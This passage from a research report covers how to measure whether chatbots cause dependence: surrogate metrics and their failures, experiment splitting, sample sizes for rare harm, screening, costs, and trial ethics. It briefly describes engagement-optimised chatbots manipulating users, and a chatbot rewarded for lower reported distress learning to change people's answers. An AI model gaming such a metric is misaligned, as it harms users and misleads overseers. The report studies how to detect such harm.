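|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions per week in the first month | 10 | 12 | +2 |
| Satisfaction after a year, predicted from sessions | 65 | 66 | +1 |
| Actual satisfaction after a year | 65 | 63 | −2 |

The index is higher for the unrestricted version, even though that version leaves people worse off. The surrogacy assumption fails because dependence lowers unrestricted users' scores by 3 points at every level of use, through lost sleep and neglected friends. Someone with 10 sessions a week scores 65 on average with the restricted version and 62 with the unrestricted one. The session count reflects the 1-point gain but not the 3-point loss. The old link between session count and score still holds in the restricted arm. Comparability also fails, but only because the new experiment includes unrestricted users.

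*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) defines the surrogate paradox as a case where a change raises the surrogate and a higher surrogate improves the outcome on average, yet the change makes the outcome worse. A strong correlation between surrogate and outcome doesn't rule this out, and neither does proof that the surrogate improves the outcome.

The paradox can also occur when the whole effect on the later outcome passes through the early measurements. Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments*, give the example of a streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also more likely to keep their subscriptions, so past data exaggerate how much extra viewing helps to keep customers. Suppose a change greatly increases viewing among loyal subscribers, who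 would have stayed anyway, and slightly reduces it among people close to cancelling. Average viewing would rise even though more people cancelled.

*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) lists three conditions that together exclude the paradox. For the chatbot example, they would be:

- with either version, people who have more sessions do better later;
- the unrestricted version shifts the whole distribution of sessions upwards, or leaves it unchanged;
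- among people with the same number of sessions, those with the unrestricted version do at least as well later.

The example fails the last condition. In a one-month trial, the company could check only whether sessions had shifted upwards, because the other conditions concern the later outcome.

A surrogate that is right on average can still hide harm to a few people. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) considers cases where a change lowers nobody's surrogate and a higher surrogate hurts nobody. The change can then harm someone only through an effect that bypasses the surrogate. For example, a chatbot could keep a small group of users awake at night without this showing up in a surrogate that counts sessions but not when they take place. Statisticians have since derived limits on the number of people for whom a favourable surrogate could be misleading, according to *A Distributionally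 Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026).

### Why optimising on a surrogate makes it fail

In the old records, the number of sessions per person varied for ordinary reasons, such as a school project or a new job. A developer who optimises for sessions looks for whatever raises that number most, and making people uneasy may be easier than giving better answers. The reasons for extra sessions then change, and the old link between sessions and the delayed outcome no longer applies.

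Athey and colleagues make the same point about advertising. When adverts are informative, people who click are more likely to buy, but clickbait adverts attract clicks from people with no interest in the product. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would reduce the error. At the workshop that Sigerson and colleagues organised, one participant described how a team could abuse a link between engagement at 7 days and at 60 days by sending everyone a notification every seven days. This would raise 7-day engagement without the later benefit.

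When a company picks the highest-scoring of many candidates, the score tends to overstate the real effect, even if nobody tries to exploit the metric. Suppose a company scores 100 versions with a surrogate index, and each score is the real long-term effect plus an unrelated error. If effects and errors both have a standard deviation of 1 point, the winning version will score about 3.5 points on average, of which only 1.8 are real. If the standard deviation of the errors is 3 points instead, the winner will score about 7.9 points on average, of which only 0.8 are real. Reinforcement learning searches through far more possibilities, so it is more likely to find large errors. If the behaviour that inflates the score also harms people, as in the invented example, the winner's real effect can be negative.

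In a trial of a restriction, an extra visit may come from usefulness in one arm and from dependence in the other. If so, visits are not a valid surrogate for the delayed outcome. Researchers should avoid comparing the arms on any surrogate that the developer optimised in either arm.

### Evidence from Netflix and Pandora

The most encouraging evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used the first 14 days of a metric to predict its 63-day average in 1,098 arms from tests of personalisation algorithms. Launch decisions based on these predictions agreed with decisions based on the full 63 days of data 95% of the time.

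Agreement was easy to achieve because most changes were not worth launching on either basis. Of the changes that the index supported launching, 79% were significant improvements after 63 days, and the index identified 65% of all such improvements. Together with the agreement rate, these figures imply that only about one arm in ten was a significant improvement, so never launching anything would have agreed with the 63-day results about 90% of the time. The first 14 days also make up 22% of the 63-day average, which makes that average easier to predict. More reassuringly, the index never supported launching a change whose 63-day result was significantly negative.

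Zhang and colleagues at Netflix argue that faster testing makes up for the improvements that short tests miss. A company would need to run about 53% more tests at two weeks each to find as many improvements as it would with longer tests, but the shorter length could free enough capacity to run up to four times as many tests. This reasoning works for product improvements, because one can substitute for another, but not for harms, because finding one harmful change doesn't help the people affected by another that the company missed. Netflix was also predicting a metric from that metric's early values, whereas a chatbot company predicting dependence from sessions would have to assume that the two are linked.

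The music service Pandora shows what can go wrong when researchers estimate such links from ordinary records. Goli, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising*, describe an experiment that randomly assigned nearly 35 million listeners to different numbers of adverts for 21 months. The effects took 12 to 15 months to level off. The team then tried to get the same answer from 18 million listeners in the control group, using standard methods for data without random assignment:

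| Method | Effect of one more advert per hour on hours listened |
|---|---|
| Randomised experiment | −2.1% |
| Simple comparison of listeners | −3.5% |
| Comparison adjusted for age, postcode and earlier use | −6.3% |
| Comparison using differences in advertisers' demand by age and area | −11.5% |
| Comparison of the same listeners over time | −6.6% |

The more elaborate methods gave worse answers than the simple one, partly because advertisers limit how often one person hears an advert. People who listen for many hours run out of adverts to hear, so in the records heavy listening goes with fewer adverts, as though adverts put people off. Observational methods even suggested that more adverts would reduce paid subscriptions, but in the experiment more adverts increased them.

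Building a surrogate index from old records involves the same kind of estimate that Goli and colleagues examined, though they didn't test a surrogate index. Most experts at Sigerson and colleagues' workshop thought that platforms should expect bias in surrogates learned from ordinary records and should learn surrogates from experiments when they can. Sigerson and colleagues cite the experiment by Goli and colleagues as evidence for this view. But participants from two organisations said surrogates learned from ordinary records had usually led them to the same launch decisions as the long-term outcome.

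The experts also preferred simple surrogates to elaborate ones. It is often hard to find a better surrogate than the early value of the outcome itself, and managers lose trust in a complicated index if nobody can explain why it moved. An index can also give a misleadingly narrow confidence interval, because the interval accounts for chance but not for the possibility that an assumption is wrong.

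The simplest surrogate, an early value of the outcome itself, is of limited use for dependence, because few people will have tried and failed to cut down within a week of opening an account. The experts said the cases where early values can perform poorly include infrequent events and new products.

### Correlated errors and experiment splitting

A company that has completed many long experiments can learn whether raising sessions tends to raise later satisfaction by plotting each experiment's effect on satisfaction against its effect on sessions and fitting a line. But even with random assignment, one arm of any experiment will contain slightly more keen users by chance. If keen users are also more satisfied, both of that arm's results will be too high. These correlated errors can make the two effects look linked when they aren't. Sigerson and colleagues suggest showing this by shuffling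 people's assignments at random. The shuffle removes any real effects, but the points will still form a sloping line.

In another invented example, each extra session caused by a change really lowers satisfaction by 0.2 points. The experiments' true effects on sessions have a variance of 1, and the chance errors have a variance of 3. When an arm's sessions are too high by chance, its satisfaction is too high by half a point per session. The fitted slope will be about

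(−0.2 × 1 + 0.5 × 3) / (1 + 3) = +0.325

The company would conclude that extra sessions are good for people. Larger experiments would help by making the errors smaller, but more experiments of the same size wouldn't, because their errors follow the same pattern.

Experiment splitting removes the bias without larger experiments. The company randomly divides the people in each experiment into two halves, A and B, each containing people from both arms. It then calculates

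slope = Σ(effect on sessions in A × effect on satisfaction in B) / Σ(effect on sessions in A × effect on sessions in B)

where Σ means adding up over all the experiments. A chance surplus of keen users in A has no connection with the people in B, so over many experiments the errors cancel out and the slope approaches −0.2. Using both halves below the line matters as well. Squaring the effect from A alone would include its errors and pull the slope towards zero.

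Bibaut and colleagues prove that methods of this kind approach the right answer as the number of experiments grows, even if each one stays small. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (Bibaut, Kallus and Lal, 2024) extends the approach to nonlinear relationships. Splitting makes each estimated effect less precise because it comes from half as many people. If the experiments barely changed the number of sessions, the denominator will be close to zero and the slope will be unstable. Splitting also can't make old experiments relevant to a new one. If every past change raised sessions by improving the answers, the results won't predict what happens when a change raises them by creating dependence.

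### What newer methods relax

Researchers have recently weakened some of the assumptions behind surrogate indices. Hung and Chen (2026), in *The Proximal Surrogate Index*, deal with hidden traits that influence both the early measurements and the outcome, such as motivation in job training. Their method needs two kinds of stand-in for the hidden trait:

- a measure that reflects the trait but that neither the treatment nor the early measurements affect, such as a test score from before the training;
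- a measure that tells researchers nothing more about the outcome once they account for the trait, the early measurements and people's backgrounds, such as a survey of confidence after the training.

On data from Job Corps, an American training programme, the method came close to the experimental result in cases where the ordinary index was biased. A chatbot trial might use a loneliness score measured before assignment as the first kind of stand-in.

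The method still requires the link to the outcome to hold across datasets once researchers account for the hidden trait, and it assumes that the treatment has no effect that bypasses the early measurements. It would therefore get the invented chatbot example wrong, because the harm bypassed the session count. Hung and Chen explain that researchers can't recover such an effect from data that don't record both treatment and outcome for any one person. *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies* (2026) combines many imperfect measurements of an unseen surrogate, but it too assumes that the treatment works only through that surrogate.

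Pooling past experiments avoids the surrogacy assumption. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) treat each experiment as one data point. For a new experiment, they find past ones whose early effects followed a similar course, estimate how early effects related to later ones in that group, and use that relationship to predict the new experiment's later effects. The later effects in past experiments include any harm that the early measurements missed, so the estimated relationship can reflect it.

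They tested the method on 196 experiments at the delivery company DoorDash, using effects from the first 20 days to predict the effect on day 55. The method's errors were substantially smaller than those of two simplified surrogate methods. The treatment effects and the ordinary outcomes also followed different trends over time, which is evidence against the usual assumptions.

The method needs many completed experiments that resemble the new one, and its theory assumes that each experiment is large enough for chance errors to be negligible. The first developer to test a restriction would have no similar experiments to draw on. A developer that did have them could still be misled. If a chatbot that creates dependence raised use in the first three weeks by the same amount as earlier versions that gave better answers, the method might match it to those versions.

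A permanent change to a chatbot goes on affecting people after the early measurements end, but most surrogate methods were designed for treatments that finish, such as a training course. *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) develops a method for treatments that continue, using surrogates measured over time.

Researchers who doubt surrogacy can also calculate how much a violation could change their estimate, using limits like those Athey and colleagues derive. In the chatbot example, suppose the company accepts that the unrestricted version could raise or lower satisfaction by up to 3 points among people with the same number of sessions. Its estimate of +1 then becomes a range from −2 to +4, so the company can't tell whether the unrestricted version helps or harms.

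### What a surrogate for dependence would need

A surrogate for dependence should measure an intermediate step by which the chatbot's behaviour leads to harm. Candidates include separation distress, lost sleep, a growing urge to use the chatbot despite falling enjoyment, and failing to keep to self-imposed limits. Researchers could measure all of these in the first month. None is a count of total use, so an index built from them could indicate a risk of harm while engagement metrics still looked good.

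The invented example shows how this could work. Suppose separation distress, on a scale from 0 to 10, averages 2.0 in the restricted arm and 3.5 in the unrestricted one. Suppose also that each point of distress predicts 2 points less satisfaction a year later among people with the same number of sessions. The difference between the arms is now

0.5 × 2 − 2 × 1.5 = −2

which matches the actual result. The index is correct only because distress happens to carry all the harm that the session count missed. If the unrestricted version also isolated people without causing them any distress, the index would still be too favourable.

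Only long experiments can show whether a surrogate index works. Researchers would need to record the early signs in the first month, then ask all participants about loss of control and damage at six months or a year. Within each experiment, they could check whether a person's assigned arm still predicted the outcome among people with the same early measurements. Athey and colleagues ran this check on the Riverside data and found clear violations of surrogacy when they used three or fewer calendar quarters of data. Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it, because a small experiment may miss a violation.

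One long experiment could reveal that an index fails, but building an index usually takes several. Sigerson and colleagues point out that researchers need at least as many long experiments as the index has early measurements, and usually more for a precise result. The experiments should also resemble the case in which people will use the index. A link between early measurements and a later outcome, learned from changing a chatbot's voice, may not hold when a developer changes the chatbot's training reward.

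Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build a "library" of surrogates that have matched long-term results in several studies. *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data* (Bernard, Lee and Wang, 2023) compares surrogates with long-term results in nine long randomised trials in development economics. Nobody appears to have done this for chatbots. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues had no later follow-up, so it can't show whether the people who were saddest to stop are the ones who would have struggled to cut down six months later.

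Until someone has tested whether early signs predict later harm, they are better reasons to extend a trial than to end it. If separation distress rises faster in the unrestricted arm, the developer has grounds to delay a launch and keep measuring. If it doesn't, the trial should still run to its planned end, because harm may develop without it. Developers should also keep the early signs out of training, because a chatbot rewarded for lowering reported distress might learn to change people's answers without making them less dependent.

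## Sample size, money and risk to participants

Long trials are expensive, and a trial of a chatbot suspected of harm may hurt some participants, so researchers need to work out how many participants are enough. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) point out in *Statistical primer* that a trial can be unethical because it is too large or too small. A trial that is too large may expose more people to risk than necessary, and one that is too small may expose people to risk without answering the question.

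### The usual calculation

By convention, researchers accept a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none. They also aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, called 80% power.

Suppose each of two arms has n people, and d is the true difference between them in standard deviations. The standard error of the estimated difference is √(2/n). If there were no real difference, chance would push the estimate more than 1.96 standard errors from zero only 5% of the time, so researchers call a result significant beyond that point. A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would reach significance in only half of all trials. To reach it in 80% of them, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

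d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7/d²

Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, rounded 15.7 up to 16 to make the rule easy to memorise. Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed:

| Effect to detect (SD) | People per arm |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 |
| 0.2 | 393 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 |
| 0.01 | 157,000 |

The required sample size depends heavily on the choice of d. *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* (Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues, 2026) recommends choosing the smallest difference that would matter in practice. It warns against copying the effect from an earlier study, because published effects tend to be too large, and suggests using the lower end of that effect's confidence interval instead. Zhao and colleagues, for example, found that loneliness was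 0.16 SD lower two weeks after a break from AI, with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.30. A trial planned to detect a difference of 0.16 SD needs about 610 people per arm, compared with about 17,400 for 0.03 SD.

Naqvi and colleagues explain that the statistician Jacob Cohen proposed the 80% convention on the assumption that a false alarm is about four times as serious as a missed effect. That assumption is hard to defend when the missed effect is harm to users. Setting the risk of each error at 5% changes the rule to about 26/d², which requires two-thirds more people.

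### When only a few people are harmed

In one of Williams and Carroll's simulations, 2% of users were vulnerable. If an unrestricted chatbot raises dependence by 0.5 SD in 2% of users and doesn't affect anyone else, the average effect across all users is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 SD.

A trial with 2,000 people per arm would include only about 40 vulnerable people in each. A typical estimate would be 0.01 SD, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.07. The chance of a significant result would be about 6%, compared with 5% if the chatbot harmed nobody. The researchers could truthfully report that any average effect was very small, even if the chatbot had ten million users and was harming 200,000 of them.

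Detecting the average effect would take 157,000 people per arm, or 314,000 in total. Researchers can reduce this number by measuring the outcome before the trial and analysing how much each person changes. *Bit by Bit*, a textbook on digital social research, cites three online experiments in which a method of this kind cut the variance of the estimates by about half. A similar reduction here would halve the required sample to about 157,000 people in total, still far more than took part in any of the chatbot trials with recruited participants described earlier.

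### Screening for vulnerable people

The sample is so large because the unaffected 98% dilute the effect 50-fold, which multiplies the required number by 50², or 2,500. If researchers could identify the vulnerable people and enrol only them, the effect would be the full 0.5 SD and 63 people per arm would be enough. With a perfect test, they would need to screen about 3,150 people to fill each arm, or 6,300 altogether.

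Suppose a questionnaire flags 80% of vulnerable people but also 10% of everyone else. Among 10,000 people, 200 of them vulnerable, it would flag 160 vulnerable people and 980 others. Only 14% of the people flagged would be vulnerable, so the average effect across everyone flagged would be 0.07 SD.

| Screening test | Average effect among those enrolled (SD) | People per arm | Total screened |
|---|---|---|---|
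| None | 0.01 | 157,000 | – |
| Flags 80% of vulnerable people and 10% of others | 0.07 | 3,190 | 56,000 |
| Flags 80% of vulnerable people and 1% of others | 0.31 | 164 | 12,700 |
| Perfect | 0.50 | 63 | 6,300 |

Even the weak test reduces the trial to about a fiftieth of the size it would be without screening. To improve the test, researchers should concentrate on reducing false alarms. If it found every vulnerable person but still flagged 10% of the others, the trial would need about 2,190 people per arm, over ten times as many as with the test that flags only 1% of the others.

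Nobody has shown that a questionnaire can predict who will become dependent on a chatbot. And researchers can only screen for kinds of vulnerability they have thought of. If they recruit lonely people and the chatbot mostly harms people with mania, they will miss the harm.

Dropout raises the numbers further. If a study needs n people and expects a share x to leave, the usual correction is to recruit n/(1 − x). With 20% dropout, 63 becomes 79. But Hickey and colleagues note that this works only if people leave at random. Suppose researchers use the test that flags 1% of people who are not vulnerable, and 40% of the vulnerable participants leave but only 20% of the rest do. The usual correction would raise the target from 164 to 243 per arm, but the study would actually need 307, because the people who stay are less likely to be vulnerable and the average effect among them is smaller. If harm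 makes people leave one arm, recruiting more people will not correct the bias.

### Counting people past a harm threshold

Researchers can also avoid averages by comparing the share of people in each arm who pass a harm threshold. For two shares p₁ and p₂, Naqvi and colleagues give

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The main outcome proposed earlier was the share of people who report both loss of control and damage, and the threshold for concern was one extra case per 100 people. Detecting a difference between 3% and 2% takes about 3,820 people per arm. If only 40% answered the final survey, as in the six-month trial by Stray and colleagues, researchers would have to recruit about 9,550 per arm.

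Using a threshold doesn't always reduce the sample size needed. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is 2 SD above the average, which about 2.3% of people exceed anyway. If the chatbot raises the scores of 2% of users by 0.5 SD, few of them will cross the threshold, and the trial would need about 458,000 people per arm, almost three times as many as a comparison of averages. If those users started 1.5 SD above everyone else, many more would cross it, and about 31,500 people per arm would be enough. A threshold also reduces the sample size when the harm is severe. For an increase of 2 SD in 2% of users, comparing the shares of people above the threshold takes about 4,600 people per arm, while comparing averages takes about 10,000.

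Counting cases therefore suits harm that is severe or that affects people who were already struggling, but it is poor at detecting mild harm to people who were doing well.

### Many outcomes and repeated looks

Testing many outcomes raises the chance of a false alarm. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of outcomes. With five outcomes, each has to reach the 1% level, which takes about 49% more people for the same power. Kirk and colleagues used a milder correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the significant results. Corrections also make real harm easier to miss, so it is better to have only one or two primary outcomes.

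Preregistration means publishing a dated plan before collecting data. The plan should name the primary outcome, the sample size, the analysis and the rules for stopping early. Researchers may still have good reasons to change the analysis, and Kirk's team marked where it departed from its plan.

Looking at the results repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If researchers test at the 5% level at five evenly spaced times and stop at the first significant result, that chance is about 14%. Stopping rules can keep it at 5%. Pocock's rule requires a p-value below about 0.016 at each of the five looks. The O'Brien–Fleming rule requires a far smaller p-value at the first look, but the threshold rises to about 0.041 by the last. It increases the largest possible sample by about 3%, compared with about 23% for Pocock's.

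Stopping early protects participants, but it can prevent researchers from measuring harm that takes six months to develop. If, after two months, the evidence reaches the threshold for stopping the trial, the researchers could move everyone in the unrestricted arm to the restricted version and keep surveying both groups. Any later difference between the groups would show how much of the harm lasted.

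### What each design costs

Published rates of pay give a rough idea of what recruited trials cost. Kirk's team paid £12 an hour, so 20 conversations of 5 to 10 minutes cost £20 to £40 per person. For 2,028 people that is at most about £81,000, before surveys, bonuses and recruitment fees. Participants in *PRISM-X* earned the same rate for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 for all 530.

Screening people first is much cheaper than recruiting enough unscreened people to detect a diluted effect. At £40 per participant, the unscreened trial of 314,000 people would cost £12.6 million. A five-minute screening questionnaire at the same hourly rate costs £1 per person. Screening and participation together would cost about £311,000 with the weaker of the two imperfect tests and about £26,000 with the better one.

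The trial that counts people with loss of control and damage would need about 19,100 recruits. If each were paid to answer four 15-minute surveys over six months, and used the chatbot as they wished without pay, the payments would total at most about £230,000.

| Design | Payments to participants | Other main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | None | Computing, and trials with real people to check the simulation |
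| Recruited participants | £20 to £40 each for a month of short weekday conversations | Training a model for each arm; participants' time |
| Withdrawal | Up to $80 each for two weeks without AI, in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues | Participants lose a tool they may need |
| Long-term holdout | None for using the product | Maintaining a second version; withholding improvements; possible lost revenue |
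| Surrogate metrics | None beyond the short trial | Several earlier long experiments from which to learn the link |

The costs to a company are harder to estimate. Besides the upkeep and withheld improvements already mentioned, Sigerson and colleagues describe competition between experiments for users. Platforms with more than ten million monthly users run at least 10,000 experiments a year, most of which last two weeks or less, so reserving a group of users for a year limits what other teams can test.

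Waiting six months for a result before releasing a new version would delay any benefit from that version. A company can avoid the delay by releasing the version to everyone except a holdout group, but then most users receive it before anyone knows whether it is safe. Lost revenue depends on how much the restriction reduces use and how many people have the restricted version. A larger restricted arm gives a more precise result but may cost the company more.

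Surveys take up participants' time even when researchers don't pay for it. A ten-minute survey of 314,000 people would take more than 52,000 hours in total. Researchers can reduce the burden by asking everyone about the primary outcome and dividing the other questions among random subgroups, but this makes the estimates from those other questions less precise.

### The emotional contagion dispute

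Facebook has already run an experiment large enough to detect an effect of 0.01 SD. For one week in January 2012, it hid some posts from the News Feeds of 689,003 people. One group saw fewer posts with positive words, another saw fewer with negative words, and two control groups had posts removed at random. Each group had about 155,000 people who posted during the week.

Adam Kramer of Facebook and two Cornell University researchers published the results in 2014. When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about one word in a thousand, or 0.02 standard deviations. The researchers called this emotional contagion. *Bit by Bit* questions whether word counts reveal people's feelings, and estimates that using data from before the experiment might have allowed it to include 350,000 fewer people.

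The study caused an outcry. *Emotional Contagion*, a later section of the same book, reports that critics objected that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms and that no outside body had meaningfully reviewed the ethics. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project did not fall under its rules because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The editor of the journal that published the study wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (Verma, 2014) that Facebook had no obligation to follow the federal rules on consent, but that its practices may not have been fully consistent with the principles of those rules.

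The bioethicist Michelle Meyer defended such experiments. *Two Cheers for Corporate Experimentation* (Meyer, 2015) describes an "A/B illusion", in which people judge a company more harshly for randomly giving users one of two versions than for giving everyone the same untested version. In the Nautilus article *Our Aversion to A/B Testing on Humans Is Dangerous*, she said that Facebook's launch had changed how people express themselves, with unknown effects on their well-being, but had provoked no comparable reaction.

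Researchers dispute whether the public has this bias. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (2019) reports evidence for it from 16 studies with 5,873 participants. Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, found a problem in the statistical analysis and say that correcting it removed the effect in all seven scenarios they tested. Their own research suggests that people dislike a company's experiment no more than the worst option in it. If they are right, people who object to a trial of a manipulative chatbot are mainly objecting to the chatbot, which is reasonable.

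Meyer's argument is strongest when a company would otherwise release the suspect version to everyone. In the example with ten million users, a release would expose 200,000 vulnerable people, while a perfectly screened trial would expose 63. The argument is much weaker if researchers build an unusually manipulative chatbot for the trial and recruit people who would never have used one. It also doesn't justify secrecy, because a company can ask people's permission before testing a product on them. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* (2014) finds that defenders of the Facebook study tended to weigh benefits against harms, while critics questioned the unequal roles of scientists and subjects. Showing that a trial exposes fewer people answers the concern about harm but not the one about unequal roles.

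The outcry may also have made companies less open about their experiments. *Bit by Bit* reports a suspicion that companies kept running them but stopped talking about them. It also says the criticism may have helped prompt Facebook to set up an ethical review process.

### Assigning people to a suspect chatbot

Medical researchers usually justify random assignment by real uncertainty about which treatment is better. For most adults, a trial of a restriction involves this uncertainty, because the unrestricted chatbot may cause dependence and the restricted one may give less useful help. There is less uncertainty for someone with a gambling problem if simulations have already shown the unrestricted version encouraging gamblers to bet. The developer should remove behaviour like that before the trial, even if this reduces the difference between the arms.

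Accepting a product's terms of service isn't consent to an experiment. Ethics committees rightly recognise this, according to Straub and Burton (2025) in *Participatory approaches should be used to address the ethics*. Researchers can get consent without revealing who has which version. They can tell everyone that the versions differ in how they were trained, that one may be more likely to flatter people or encourage attachment, and that anyone can leave without losing the pay already earned. This warning may make participants in both arms more guarded and so reduce the effect, but leaving it out would hide the main risk from them.

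Monitoring can't depend only on participants' complaints. Kirk's team provided a "Report Harm" button during every conversation, and participants used it only for technical problems, which is reassuring about sudden distress. But someone gradually becoming dependent may feel no reason to press it, and someone the chatbot has manipulated may be grateful to the chatbot. An independent committee should therefore see the results for each arm during the trial, including lost sleep and failed attempts to cut down, and have the power to stop the trial. Researchers should also agree in advance when to withdraw an individual, for example if someone reports suicidal thoughts, regardless of the average results.

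Starting with a small group protects participants better, because even well-meant changes can backfire. Straub and Burton describe an experiment in which researchers publicly corrected 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false political news. The users then shared more low-quality, partisan and toxic content.

Excluding vulnerable people can defeat the purpose of the trial, even though it looks like the safest choice. If researchers used the weak screening test to exclude them, it would remove 80% of the vulnerable people, and the rest would make up about 0.45% of participants. The average effect would fall to about 0.002 SD, which would take about 3 million people per arm to detect. A reassuring result from a trial of ordinary size would therefore provide almost no evidence about the people most at risk.

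Standard lists of vulnerable groups aren't enough to decide whom to protect either. In *Public attitudes towards social media field experiments*, Straub, Burton and colleagues (2024) cite an analysis of 355 official research-ethics documents from 107 countries that found 68 categories of vulnerability. They prefer to consider the situations that make a person vulnerable. A healthy adult who has just lost a partner might belong to no official category and still be at high risk from a companion chatbot.

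A better option is to recruit vulnerable people who already use the unrestricted product. Researchers would randomly move half of them to the restricted version and let the others continue as before. They would monitor both groups in the same way and offer the second group the restricted version at the end. Nobody would receive a chatbot more harmful than the one they had already chosen. Because these people have already been exposed to the unrestricted version, measuring how much harm the restriction prevents would still require new users. Researchers could start with low-risk adults and enrol more vulnerable people only if the early results gave no sign of serious harm.
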